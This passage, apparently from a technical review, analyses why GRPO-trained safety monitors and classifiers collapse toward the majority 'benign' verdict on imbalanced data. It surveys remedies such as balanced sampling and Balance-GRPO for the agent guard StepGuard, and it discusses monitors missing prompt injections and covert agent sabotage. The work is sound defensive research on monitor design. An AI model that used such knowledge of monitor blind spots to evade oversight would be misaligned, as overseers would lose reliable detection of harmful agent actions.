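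These counts assume the same flag rate on every transcript. If the flag rate varies around the same average, mixed groups are rarer still. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for success rates and measures the effect on a model learning to solve grade-school mathematics problems. With two answers per problem, 56% of groups would be uniform (both right or both wrong) if every problem had the average success rate. The measured figure was 90%, because the model always failed on over half of the problems and always succeeded on nearly a quarter.

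Learning stops completely when a model always gives the same wrong answer to a prompt. Li and Ng (2025) prove in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that such a model is at a stationary point, where the expected reward and its gradient are both zero. A monitor that always answers "benign" is in this position on malicious transcripts. A language model never assigns exactly zero probability to a verdict, so recovery remains possible in principle, though very slow.

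Switching to balanced data at this point stops the drift but doesn't reverse it. At f = 0.001, a balanced batch of 256 would contain about one mixed group from each class. If the monitor still can't tell the classes apart, the two groups' effects on the flag rate cancel. It can recover only by using these few groups to learn how the classes differ. Balancing the data from the first step is therefore much more useful than balancing it after a collapse.

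A penalty for moving away from the starting model can keep a monitor from collapsing completely to one verdict. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) analyse this penalty in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* and give 0.04 as its default strength in one widely used software library. Their analysis implies an upward push of 0.04 × (f₀ − f) on the log-odds, where f₀ is the starting model's flag rate. If f₀ is one half and the groups have eight answers, an undiscriminating monitor would settle at a flag rate of about 8% when p is 0.45, and about 0.8% when p is 0.02. The default penalty therefore prevents complete collapse but still allows severe collapse. Some training runs, including those in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, omit the penalty.

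### Class weights cancel in standard GRPO

Multiplying the reward for correct verdicts on malicious transcripts by a weight w, such as 49 at p = 0.02, has no effect under standard GRPO, although it seemed a simple fix based on the expected-reward calculation.

All the answers in a group concern the same transcript, so they share one true label and one weight. Multiplying every reward in the group by w multiplies the mean by w and the standard deviation by w, and the advantage stays the same:

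(w × reward − w × mean) ÷ (w × standard deviation) = (reward − mean) ÷ standard deviation

In the BevBuzz example, the monitor correctly answered "unsafe" once and answered "safe" seven times. With a weight of 49, the right answer scores 49 and the others score 0. The mean is 6.125 and the standard deviation is about 16.2, so the right answer's advantage is 42.875 ÷ 16.2, or +2.65, the same as without the weight.

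A constant added to every reward in the group also cancels out. A developer who subtracts 49 points for each missed attack, instead of adding 49 for each catch, gets the same advantages again. Vojnovic and Yun state the general property that GRPO's advantages do not change when the rewards in a group are shifted or scaled. With only two answers per group, the advantages depend only on which answer got the higher reward.

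The mistake is easy to miss because the weighting still changes the average reward on a training dashboard. At w = 49, the plotted reward tracks balanced accuracy, but the updates are the same as with the unweighted reward.

The weight cancels because of the division by the group's own standard deviation. Variants that omit this division, such as Dr. GRPO and the training method of the chat guard RSafe, keep the weight. The push on an undiscriminating monitor is then (w × p − (1 − p)) × f(1 − f), which is zero at w = 49 when p is 0.02. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch also keeps the weight, because the batch contains both classes. Developers need to check the code, because a method's name doesn't reliably indicate which division it uses. For example, the baseline that Nie and colleagues call DrGRPO does divide by the group's standard deviation.

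A weight applied to the advantage after normalisation also keeps its effect. The factor in front is again w × p − (1 − p), but multiplied by √(f(1 − f)). The weight can only strengthen signals that already exist. In the batch of 256 above, it would multiply the effect of about 0.8 malicious groups on average by 49. This balances the average update but makes individual updates erratic, because about half of the batches have no corrective signal and the rest have a very large one.

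A class weight may not cancel completely if the reward includes terms that the weight does not multiply. Suppose the monitor earns w for a right verdict and 1 for correct formatting. One of its eight answers is right, and one of the seven wrong answers also has broken formatting. Without a class weight (w = 1), the right answer's advantage is +2.00. With a weight of 49, it is +2.65. The weight makes the verdict more important relative to the formatting, but multiplying the verdict reward by 49 raises the advantage by only about a third. If all eight answers are well formatted, the formatting term is the same for each and the weight cancels completely.

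Many implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is not quite exact. With a constant of 0.00001, which Mroueh uses in one illustration, a weight of 49 would change the advantage in the BevBuzz example by less than 0.01 per cent.

### How often groups carry no signal

Most measurements of uniform groups come from models that solve mathematics problems, where "right" means a correct final answer. These measurements show how often the signal is lost, but they provide no evidence about class skew because mathematics problems have no benign and malicious classes.

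Bay and Yearick used 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for an 8-billion-parameter model. With groups of eight attempts, 44% of the problems would yield no signal, and with groups of 64, 17% still would. The model had failed or succeeded in all 64 recorded attempts on 11.2% of the problems, so larger groups would be unlikely to help much on those. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* found average no-signal rates of 28% to 45% during training, for models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Across 245 training configurations, the rate over the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy.

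The overall rate of uniform groups cannot distinguish a perfect monitor from an always-benign one, because it is 100% for both. When 2% of transcripts are malicious (p = 0.02), every verdict is right in all of the perfect monitor's groups and in 98% of the always-benign monitor's groups. In the other 2%, every verdict is wrong. A more useful measure is the share of malicious transcripts whose groups are all wrong, which is zero for the perfect monitor and 100% for the always-benign one.

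### Remedies that restore signal

Nie and colleagues replace the group comparison with a fixed reference, giving every right answer +1 and every wrong answer −1, so groups whose answers are all right or all wrong still provide a training signal. With four answers per problem, their mathematics model reached 73.8% accuracy after 200 steps, compared with 28.4% for normalised GRPO and 25.5% before training. With eight answers the gap was much smaller, 85.8% against 81.7%, and on a harder set of problems the fixed reference did worse, at 29.3% against 32.3%. The untrained model solved 81.4% of a 200-question sample under a different evaluation procedure, so part of the four-answer gain may reflect learning to finish and format answers.

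The fixed reference leaves the skew in place for a monitor. Nie and colleagues show that the average update under this reference is twice the gradient of the success rate. For an undiscriminating monitor, that average is 2 × (2p − 1) × f(1 − f), which is zero only on balanced data. If the monitor always answers "safe", the 98% of groups in which every answer is correct strengthen that verdict, and the 2% in which every answer is wrong weaken it. The fixed reference does have an advantage over standard GRPO, because a class weight would not cancel, so a developer could combine a class weight with it.

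*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* instead adds invented rewards to uniform groups. These are used only to calculate the mean and standard deviation, so the real answers get a non-zero advantage. With this method, one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 74.1% accuracy, compared with 65.0% with GRPO. Under the paper's formulas, in the batch above, where 85% of groups are uniform, each answer in an all-right group would get an advantage of about +0.81 and each answer in an all-wrong group about −0.81. The two kinds of group have equal weight, so the benign majority again determines the direction of the update.

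Dropping uniform groups is the best-known remedy. *DAPO* (2025) uses a version called dynamic sampling, in which the trainer keeps drawing prompts and discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong, until the batch contains only mixed groups. In the comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model, dynamic sampling scored 68.3% and required 1.8 times as much answer generation as GRPO. Dropping uniform groups without replacing them scored 67.1%.

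On imbalanced monitor data, dynamic sampling can speed up a collapse. A monitor that can't tell the two classes apart produces mixed groups at the same rate in both, so filtering out uniform groups does not change the class ratio. At f = 0.02 and p = 0.02, the trainer would need about 1,715 transcripts to collect 256 mixed groups, and only about five of those groups would come from malicious transcripts. The downward push would rise nearly sevenfold, from 0.048 to 0.32, because the uniform groups that diluted it would be gone.

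Filtering helps more when the monitor has some skill. If it flags 30% of malicious transcripts and 2% of benign ones, 94% of its malicious groups are mixed, compared with 15% of its benign ones, and filtering raises the malicious share of the batch from 2% to about 11%. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) proves for GRPO in general that every rule for choosing prompts amounts to a different training objective. Filtering out uniform groups favours transcripts on which the monitor's verdicts vary, and these need not be evenly divided between the classes.

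The collapse on the MIMIC dataset in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* fits this account. The classifier predicted from hospital discharge notes whether patients would be readmitted. When the researchers dropped uniform groups but did not balance the classes, the classifier predicted readmission for 6% of patients, although 22% were readmitted.

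### Remedies that keep answers varied

Other remedies try to prevent answers from becoming uniform. One is to raise the upper clipping limit, as Xiong and colleagues did for their judge. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that this preserved variety and reduced premature convergence on one kind of answer. If a monitor outputs "unsafe" 2% of the time, a limit of 28% instead of 20% lets one round of updates raise this to about 2.6% instead of 2.4% before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. This favours the rare verdict slightly, but only when the monitor has correctly flagged a malicious transcript. The higher limit does not change how many benign transcripts push the monitor towards "safe". It also has no effect on the first update after sampling, because no probability has moved yet.

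*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) replaced dynamic sampling with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output and so makes uniform groups less likely. Li and Ng argue theoretically for maintaining variety because a model that no longer produces an answer cannot learn that it is right. Applied to the verdict, the bonus pulls the flag rate towards one half on every transcript, benign or malicious. This can keep both verdicts in use long enough for the monitor to learn to tell the classes apart, but the bonus counters a constant verdict only by making verdicts more random.

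Guessing is a separate problem when there are only two verdicts. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* points out that when right answers are rare in a group, GRPO gives a lucky guess the same large advantage as a well-reasoned answer. Its proposed method, SignBalance, gives every right answer the same positive advantage, set to 1, and scales the penalty for wrong answers so that the advantages in each group sum to zero. On eight mathematics benchmarks, half of them with small sets of possible answers, a 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 36.6% with SignBalance and 34.2% with GRPO.

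On monitor data the same formula could make a collapse worse. A lone correct flag on a malicious transcript would get +1 and a lone false alarm on a benign one −7, compared with +2.65 and −2.65 under GRPO. Averaged over the eight answers, the benign group's push on the log-odds would be seven times as large as the malicious group's, and benign transcripts already outnumber malicious ones 49 to 1. Even balanced data would not remove the drift, because the verdict the monitor already favoured would get the larger push.

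## Experiments on balanced sampling

In theory, balancing the training data removes the average push towards a constant verdict. Two teams have tested this by training models using GRPO with and without balancing. One model judges steps in mathematical solutions, and the other classifies long documents. The closest experiment on a guard for agents is a StepGuard run that upsampled the data to a 70:30 mix.

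### A judge of mathematical steps

Xiong and colleagues labelled millions of solution steps without human annotators. Their solver, a language model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, wrote 16 solutions to each problem. They kept 40,000 problems that the solver sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The solver then completed each solution 16 times from the end of every step. They estimated the chance of success from that point as the share of completions with the right final answer.

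The researchers compared three rules for using these estimates to label a step "correct". The lenient rule requires at least one of the 16 completions to succeed. The ratio rule divides the chance of success after the step by the chance before it and requires the result to be above a threshold. The effective-reward rule takes the chance of success after the step, adds a bonus or penalty for how the step changed the chance that the best of four attempts succeeds, and requires the total to be positive.

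The lenient rule labelled 70.2% of the smaller solver's steps "correct", because a bad step often leaves some chance of recovery. If a step cuts the number of successes from 10 in 16 to 1 in 16, for example, the lenient rule still labels it "correct", whereas the ratio rule labels it "incorrect" because the ratio is 0.1. Excluding problems that the solver never solved probably added to the skew, since few steps in those problems could have been labelled "correct". With a threshold of 0.8, the ratio rule labelled 56.5% of steps "correct".

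The labels are also noisy. If the true chance of success after a step is 5%, all 16 completions fail about 44% of the time, so the lenient rule labels such steps almost at random.

To balance the data, the researchers discarded examples of the more common label until both labels were equally common. They tested the judges on ProcessBench, a set of 3,500 solutions in which human annotators marked the first wrong step, if there was one. The score is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a judge that approves everything scores zero.

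With balanced data and the ratio rule, the 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 60.5. Without balancing it averaged 47.9. On GSM8K, the part of ProcessBench with grade-school problems, its accuracy on flawed solutions fell from 66.5% to 42.5%, while its accuracy on correct ones rose from 80.0% to 95.5%. The other two labelling rules gave the same pattern. The accuracies below are averages over the four parts of ProcessBench, with the balanced run first in each cell:

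| Labelling rule | Accuracy on flawed solutions | Accuracy on correct solutions | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 55.0% → 28.4% | 52.9% → 68.7% | 53.8 → 40.0 |
| Effective reward | 63.9% → 38.2% | 60.3% → 70.3% | 61.9 → 49.4 |
| Ratio | 58.9% → 35.8% | 62.8% → 72.8% | 60.5 → 47.9 |

Part of the drop occurred because the harmonic mean penalises lopsided accuracy. Under the ratio rule, the plain average of the two accuracies fell by 6.5 points, about half as much as the score. The judge had become more willing to approve steps and somewhat worse at telling good steps from bad ones. The loss was clearest on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, where accuracy on flawed solutions fell by 20 points and accuracy on correct ones did not rise.

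Xiong and colleagues got the same score of 47.9 from a different failure when they kept the balancing but trained the judge to answer without reasoning first. Its accuracy on flawed solutions fell to 39.8%, but its accuracy on correct solutions stayed almost the same, at 61.8%. Only the accuracies on each class show which of the two judges had become biased.

It is unclear how skewed the data has to be for this to happen. The 56.5% share is for the smaller solver's data at a threshold of 0.8. The judge in the ablation was trained on the larger solver's data at a threshold of 0.7, and more steps count as "correct" at a lower threshold. The paper does not give the share for that data, but it may have been well above 56.5%. A constant verdict may then have earned more than 0.565, which makes it less certain that the collapse was premature.

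In Appendix A.4, Xiong and colleagues explain the bias as overfitting to the more common label. Training became unstable, but the published scores show only a partial collapse, because the judge still caught some flawed solutions and a fully collapsed judge would have caught none.

The researchers combined balancing with the higher upper clipping limit to avoid the stall after about 200 steps. Groups of four answers made a stall more likely. If the judge is right 90% of the time on a given step, about 34% of groups of four contain both right and wrong answers, compared with 57% of groups of eight. A stall after 200 steps would waste most of a full run, which lasted 800 steps and took about five days on eight GPUs.

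### A classifier of long documents

*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* reports the base rates, so its classifier, EXTC, can be examined more closely. EXTC is a 4-billion-parameter model that reads a document, writes out its reasoning and gives a label. Before reinforcement learning, it was trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning. The researchers balanced the data for this stage by repeating examples of the rarer classes until all classes were equally common, so any later bias developed after training on balanced data.

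The researchers used three main tasks. In ContractNLI, the classifier labels a claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned by a non-disclosure agreement, and the rarest label makes up 11% of the data. In ICLR Review, it predicts from the reviews whether a conference accepted a paper, and the rarer outcome makes up 37%. In MIMIC Readmission, it predicts from a discharge summary whether a patient will return to hospital, and 22% of patients did.

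At the start of reinforcement learning, most groups of eight answers provided no training signal. On ContractNLI, 18.8% of groups were mixed, compared with 21.9% on ICLR Review and 28.5% on MIMIC, so a random batch of 16 documents would contain only three to five mixed groups.

The training method, Balanced Dynamic GRPO (BD-GRPO), fills each batch as follows:

1. It gives each class a quota. With two classes and a batch of 16, each class gets eight places.
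2. It draws six times as many candidates as there are places, separately for each class, and the model writes eight answers to each candidate.
3. It discards the candidates whose answers are all right or all wrong, and fills each class's places from those that remain.
4. If a class has too few mixed groups, it fills the remaining places with random examples of that class.

The order matters because, as with dynamic sampling, filtering alone does not balance the classes. If both MIMIC classes produced mixed groups equally often, a filtered batch of 16 without quotas would contain only three or four patients who returned to hospital.

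The ablation removed the class quotas and left the other training settings unchanged. A separate run kept the quotas and removed the filter. The scores are macro-F1, which averages over the classes a measure that combines hit rate and precision:

| Run | ContractNLI | ICLR Review | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.620 |
| BD-GRPO | 0.851 | 0.825 | 0.652 |
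| Without class balancing | 0.857 | 0.823 | 0.586 |
| Without filtering | 0.841 | 0.817 | 0.645 |

On MIMIC, the unbalanced run scored lower than the model had before reinforcement learning, even though the researchers kept the checkpoint with the best validation score from each run. It predicted a return to hospital for only 6% of patients. On ContractNLI, the unbalanced run scored slightly higher than the balanced one, although ContractNLI's rarest class is only half as common as MIMIC's. Its explanations got worse, however, with the score for how well the contract supports them falling from 0.599 to 0.561.

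The published scores are detailed enough to estimate how many of the 1,000 MIMIC test patients each version classified correctly. The counts below are reconstructions from rounded figures, so they are approximate:

| Version | Caught, of 220 who returned | False alarms, of 780 who did not | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 94 | 140 | 73% |
| BD-GRPO | 87 | 88 | 78% |
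| Without class balancing | 40 | 20 | 80% |
| Always "will not return" | 0 | 0 | 78% |

The unbalanced run missed more than four fifths of the patients who returned, yet it had the highest accuracy. Before reinforcement learning, the classifier's error rates gave a break-even base rate of about 30%. The actual rate was well below that, at 22%, so always predicting that a patient would not return would have earned more reward than the classifier did. Much of this collapse may therefore have been the optimal response to the reward. The model raised its accuracy by flagging only the clearest cases, as in the bell-curve example.

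Balanced sampling cut the classifier's false alarms by more than a third while preserving most of its correct detections. However, the resulting classifier was no more accurate than one that always gives the same verdict.

### Weak evidence and imbalance together

The results may differ between the tasks because imbalance causes collapse mainly when the text gives weak evidence for the label. An agreement usually contains the answer to a question about its terms, but a discharge summary gives only weak evidence of whether a patient will return. Few patients therefore look more likely than not to return, so a classifier that maximises accuracy will rarely predict a return.

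This is an interpretation, since the EXTC researchers did not vary the strength of the evidence and the tasks differ in several other ways. All the ContractNLI runs included a small entropy bonus, which keeps answers varied, while the MIMIC and ICLR Review runs had none. ContractNLI has three classes, so its most common class could make up between about 45% and 78% of the data, and a constant verdict may earn much less there than on MIMIC. ContractNLI documents average about 2,200 tokens, and MIMIC documents about 3,200. Each configuration ran only once, so the gap between 0.857 and 0.851 could easily be due to chance.

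The unbalanced run also kept the filter, which can speed up a collapse. No run removed both the quotas and the filter, so it is unknown how far ordinary GRPO would have drifted on the same patients.

ICLR Review is a somewhat useful comparison because, like MIMIC, it has two classes and no entropy bonus. On ICLR Review, the classifier started with a balanced accuracy of 82%, and removing the quotas made almost no difference. But the classes are also less skewed than in MIMIC, so either the stronger evidence or the milder imbalance could explain the result.

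Results from supervised training are consistent with the explanation. *TWGuard* (2026) describes a guard that detects unsafe prompts in Taiwanese usage, made by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3, an existing guard model, on data in which only 7.18% of the prompts were unsafe. The model did not collapse, and on the test set its hit rate rose from 56.4% to 94.0% while its false-alarm rate fell from 2.6% to 0.2%. Before fine-tuning, its error rates gave a break-even base rate of about 4.4%, which is below 7.18%, so it was already doing better on the training data than a constant verdict would have.

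*Class Unbiasing for Generalization in Medical Diagnosis* (2025) reports the opposite outcome on DAIC-WOZ, a set of clinical interviews for detecting depression. Standard supervised training produced a classifier that always predicted the majority class, with about 70% accuracy on the training set. Giving the rarer class more weight, which can discourage constant predictions but gives the classifier no new evidence, helped only partly.

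Xiong and colleagues' judge loosely fits the explanation. Its labels were noisy, and even with balanced data it handled only 59% of flawed solutions correctly. A direct test would vary base rate and difficulty separately within one task, for example by training on the MIMIC patients at several class ratios, with and without information that makes the outcome easier to predict.

The explanation implies that, for agent monitors, the risk of collapse depends on the kind of misbehaviour. A monitor trained on skewed data could learn to recognise blatant prompt injections, like the one in the BevBuzz case, and still collapse on covert sabotage that looks like ordinary work.

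### Why equal counts do not give equal signal

A batch with equal numbers of malicious and benign transcripts can still provide much more training signal about one class than the other. If a batch has eight of each, and the monitor answers every transcript eight times, it might be right 60% of the time on each malicious transcript and 95% of the time on each benign one. On average, 7.9 of the malicious groups would then contain both right and wrong answers, but only 2.7 of the benign groups would. Most of the signal would come from the class that the monitor handles worse, which is helpful.

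If the monitor always catches the same half of the malicious transcripts and always misses the other half, its hit rate is 50%, but none of its malicious groups are mixed. Only the benign groups then provide a signal, and they can push the monitor further towards "benign" even though the batch is balanced.

The EXTC researchers saw a milder version of this problem. When they balanced the batches but did not filter them, the uninformative groups were spread unevenly across the classes, and the model swung between over-predicting one class and another. The unfiltered run took three to five times as long as BD-GRPO to reach its best balanced accuracy. It also had a lower clipping limit, which may explain part of the difference.

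BD-GRPO is designed to equalise the number of mixed groups, which is a better target than the number of examples but still only approximate. Under standard GRPO, a group with four right answers out of eight has about 1.5 times the standard deviation of a group with one, and so has about 1.5 times as much influence on the monitor. Balance can also fail when a class has too few mixed groups, because the random examples that fill the remaining places will mostly be uninformative.

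A filter without quotas does not provide this protection. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) trains a guard for text, images, video and audio, and its GRPO stage uses only examples for which the fine-tuned model produced mixed groups.

*VULPO* (2025), which trains a vulnerability detector by reinforcement learning, reports that finding the specific flaw in vulnerable code is much harder than recognising that the flaw is absent from the patched version. It warns that this difference can bias training towards the easier negative verdicts. A monitor of agents may face the same asymmetry if it has to find one harmful tool call in a long transcript.

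Balanced examples can also be too easy to teach a detector anything, or can teach it the wrong thing. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a hallucination detector on equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated answers. When they also trained the model writing the hallucinations, rewarding it for fooling the detector, the detector's average macro-F1 on 11 tests rose from 82.5 to 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two. When they left the writing model unchanged, the detector's score rose to 83.3 and then fell to 73.6. They conclude that the hallucinations have to become harder as the detector improves. Balancing the classes did not prevent the fall, although the average score is not enough to tell whether the detector's verdicts became one-sided.

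A paired test can show whether they did. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) tests another GRPO-trained detector of vulnerable code on pairs consisting of a vulnerable function and its patched version. The detector gets credit only if it classifies both correctly, and it did so for 37.8% of the pairs. A detector that always gives the same verdict would score zero, and one that calls most functions vulnerable can have a high hit rate but still do badly on the pairs. The same test would suit agent monitors trained on pairs of transcripts that share a beginning, such as StepGuard.

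A training set with equal numbers of each verdict can still be unbalanced in other ways. *ProGuard* (2025) trained a guard for text and images on several sets of 60,000 examples with different mixes of input types. When only 10,000 of the examples were images without text, the guard failed almost completely at judging the safety of such images. With equal shares of each input type, it performed well on all of them. By analogy, a monitor trained on equal numbers of malicious and benign transcripts could still miss a rare type of attack.

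### What balancing costs

Discarding majority examples does little harm if enough examples remain. Xiong and colleagues had about 3.46 million labelled steps from the smaller solver. Under the lenient rule, balancing these would discard about 40% and leave about 2.1 million. A run of 800 training steps with 1,024 prompts each uses only about 819,000, so the judge could not have seen all the remaining examples. The main waste was the compute spent on labelling, which took about 14 days on eight GPUs for the larger solver.

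Balancing by discarding benign transcripts loses much more data when misbehaviour is rare. A set of 4,000 transcripts with a base rate of 2% contains 80 malicious ones, so balancing it leaves only 160 transcripts. The discarded transcripts may include unusual but harmless behaviour that the monitor needs to be trained on to avoid false alarms.

*TWGuard* gives a rough measure of this drawback. Balancing reduced its training set from 16,267 prompts to 2,336. On a test set of 133 unsafe and 532 safe prompts, the guard trained on the balanced set caught 128 unsafe prompts and raised five false alarms, while the guard trained on the full set caught 125 and raised one. Balancing changed both the class mix and the amount of data, so the comparison cannot show which caused the extra false alarms. The two guards also differed by only a few prompts on each measure.

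Repeating minority examples balances the classes without discarding data. *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026) describes a supervised classifier of medical notes whose developers decided against discarding examples because it reduces the variety of the training data. They instead drew examples at random with replacement and gave the rarer class a higher probability. Balancing the set of 4,000 transcripts this way would train the monitor on each malicious transcript about 49 times as often as on each benign one. Repetition is somewhat more useful in GRPO than in supervised training because the model writes new answers each time. But once the monitor has memorised the 80 malicious transcripts, every answer in their groups is correct and it learns nothing more from them.

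Collecting more minority examples is better still, and they can come from earlier rounds of human annotation. The *RecGPT Technical Report* describes using such examples to correct majority class bias in the supervised judges that assess recommendations on Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform. The method also reduces the majority class, preferentially keeping its most recent examples. The paper reports better accuracy, especially on the minority classes, but gives no figures for the effect. Because the minority examples are older on average, a judge could learn to associate outdated products with the minority verdict, and a monitor could make the same mistake with transcripts from an older agent.

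*DT-Guard* (2026), a guard for the text that language models read and write, balances its classes only partly, aiming for 55% safe, 40% unsafe and 5% borderline examples. Its developers wanted enough safe examples to limit false alarms and enough borderline ones to teach the guard about ambiguous cases. This sampling and a separate balancing of risk categories reduced their data by about 28%, from 1,121,574 examples to 811,897. A 55:40 mix of safe and unsafe examples would weakly push a monitor towards "safe" if it could not tell the classes apart, but would hardly affect one that separates them well.

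## Experiments on reweighting rewards and advantages

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts without changing the data, so a developer need not discard benign transcripts or repeat malicious ones. Early work with Q-learning multiplied the reward by a class weight. The two main experiments with GRPO, on a guard for agents and a hallucination detector, multiplied the advantage instead.

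### Larger rewards for the rare class in Q-learning

Lin and colleagues trained a Q-learning classifier that gained 1 point for classifying a rare example correctly and lost 1 point for classifying it incorrectly. For common examples, it gained or lost a smaller amount, λ. The classifier did best when λ equalled the ratio of rare to common examples, which was about 0.02 in one training set with 250 positive film reviews and 12,000 negative ones.

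The rule works because a Q-network learns to predict the reward for each answer and gives the answer with the highest prediction. If later rewards are ignored, Elkan's rule gives a threshold of λ ÷ (1 + λ), so the network should answer "rare" whenever a review has more than about a 2% chance of being in the rare class. The size of the reward also directly affects training, because the network adjusts its predictions towards the rewards it receives.

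Lin and colleagues tested each classifier on equal numbers of both classes and scored it by the geometric mean of its accuracies on the two classes, which is zero for a classifier that always gives the same verdict. An ordinary supervised network trained on the 250 and 12,000 reviews scored 0.034, so it had almost completely collapsed. A supervised network with a class-weighted loss scored 0.559, and the Q-learning classifier scored 0.682. No experiment tested the reward weights without the rule that ends a run at every error on a rare example, so that rule may account for part of the Q-learning classifier's gain over the class-weighted network. On one set of images with a 0.5% imbalance, a supervised network with an adjusted decision threshold beat Q-learning, scoring 0.901 against 0.890.

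Yang, El-Bouri and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-class Imbalanced Training*, extended the rule to any number of classes by making the reward for each class inversely proportional to its number of examples. They used it to screen emergency patients for COVID-19 and to sort intensive-care patients into five kinds of acute illness. On the COVID-19 task, they set every model's decision threshold to reach a sensitivity of about 90%, and their classifier then had the best balance between the classes in three of four hospital groups.

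GRPO compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt instead of learning to predict rewards. It then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels a class weight on the reward, so developers who use standard GRPO have to apply the weight after that division.

### The data behind StepGuard

StepGuard, the guard for agent tool calls by Zheng and colleagues, is the most direct test of reweighting on a monitor. Its training data come from an automatic generator called StepGen. For each scenario, StepGen picks a source of risk, a way for the agent to fail, a type of harm and 8 to 15 tools. A language model then writes a plan with exactly one unsafe decision. Another call to the model simulates the agent and the tools' replies. If the risk is a prompt injection, this call places the hostile text in a reply just before the unsafe decision.

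The generator then adds the two safe continuations and the harmless task described earlier. For 15 especially sensitive tools, including payment services and a command line, it also pairs each unsafe call with an authorised call to the same tool.

A program checks the format of every set of transcripts, and a language model scores its realism and labels. In one batch of 5,250 sets, 1,630 passed both checks. Zheng and colleagues tested two parts of the design in the supervised stage, holding the number of examples constant. Adding labels for intermediate steps raised average accuracy on whole transcripts from 80.4% to 83.8%. Adding the harmless tasks raised the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate) on a set of explicitly harmful agent tasks from 69.2 to 75.2.

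The generator produced 7,907 safe records and 2,908 unsafe ones. Zheng and colleagues balanced the classes by sampling, and the final 7,000 training examples contain 3,500 of each. Since class counts did not cause StepGuard's over-flagging, its main experiment tests whether reweighting can correct a one-sided monitor, whatever the cause.

### Balance-GRPO

StepGuard receives a reward of 0.5 for a correct verdict and another 0.5 if it also identifies the correct type of risk. Zheng and colleagues' method, Balance-GRPO, computes advantages from these rewards as standard GRPO does, then multiplies each advantage by two factors.

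The first factor corrects for the number of examples of each class in the batch:

class-count factor = batch size ÷ (2 × number of examples in this class)

The second depends on how well the guard is currently doing on each class. Let the gap be its accuracy on safe examples minus its accuracy on unsafe ones, measured on the answers in the current batch, minus a target value. Then:

- for safe examples, accuracy factor = 1 + 2 × (−gap) if the gap is negative, and 1 otherwise
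- for unsafe examples, accuracy factor = 1 + 2 × gap if the gap is positive, and 1 otherwise

The published settings use a multiplier of 2 and keep the effective weight between 0.75 and 1.5. A "deadband" of 0.02 keeps the method from reacting to very small gaps.

Suppose a batch has 36 safe and 28 unsafe examples, and the guard is as accurate as StepGuard was after supervised training, at 69.3% on safe cases and 91.1% on unsafe ones. The paper gives no value for the target, so this example uses zero. The class-count factors are 64 ÷ 72, or 0.89, for safe examples and 64 ÷ 56, or 1.14, for unsafe ones. Safe accuracy minus unsafe accuracy is −0.218, so the accuracy factor is 1.436 for safe examples and 1 for unsafe ones. Multiplying the two factors gives weights of about 1.28 for safe examples and 1.14 for unsafe ones.

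Now take a safe transcript that the guard wrongly flags in seven of its eight answers. The lone right answer would have an advantage of +2.65 under plain GRPO, and each wrong one −0.38. With the weight of 1.28, these become +3.38 and −0.48. (The advantage of the lone right answer is +2.65 whether or not it names the right type of risk, because a single non-zero reward in a group gives the same advantage at any size.)

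### Static remedies reversed the bias

Zheng and colleagues compared Balance-GRPO with plain GRPO and with two simpler remedies for over-flagging. One changed the training mix to 70% safe and 30% unsafe examples. The other kept the balanced mix but gave safe examples a constant weight of 1.5 and unsafe ones 0.5. Their accuracies, with the supervised starting point for comparison, were:

| Training | Accuracy on safe cases | Accuracy on unsafe cases | Balanced accuracy |
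|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 69.3% | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| Plain GRPO | 75.3% | 88.3% | 81.8% |
| 70:30 safe upsampling | 84.5% | 76.2% | 80.4% |
| Fixed weights, 1.5 and 0.5 | 85.4% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| Balance-GRPO | 78.4% | 86.4% | 82.4% |

The two static remedies, upsampling and fixed weights, both overcorrected. The guards trained with them missed 23.8% and 22.5% of unsafe cases respectively, compared with 8.9% for the supervised model. The gap between the classes was about 8 points with both fixed weights and Balance-GRPO, but in opposite directions. A developer who looked only at the size of the gap would consider these two guards equally good, although the one with fixed weights misses far more attacks.

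The differences in balanced accuracy are much smaller, at 2.2 points from best to worst. The weights mostly traded errors on one class for errors on the other. Compared with plain GRPO, Balance-GRPO gained 3.1 points on safe cases and lost 1.9 on unsafe ones.

Zheng and colleagues do not specify whether the fixed weights multiplied the rewards or the advantages. Their result makes it much more likely that they multiplied the advantages, because weights on the rewards would have cancelled out, and the guard should then have ended up close to plain GRPO's 75.3% and 88.3%.

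The earlier theory helps to explain the overshoot. If training can only make a monitor flag more or less often across the board, plain GRPO on balanced data moves it towards equal error rates on the two classes. This fits plain GRPO's narrowing of StepGuard's gap from 21.8 points to 13.0. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 make safe examples count three times as much as unsafe ones for the whole run, which changes where the monitor settles. By the same calculation, a guard that separates the classes as well as the plain GRPO version and writes eight answers per input would end up at about 93% accuracy on safe cases and only 62% on unsafe ones. The run stopped well short of that, so longer training might have made the bias worse. Balance-GRPO's accuracy factors return to 1 as the gap closes, so with a target of zero they speed up the movement towards equal error rates without changing where it ends.

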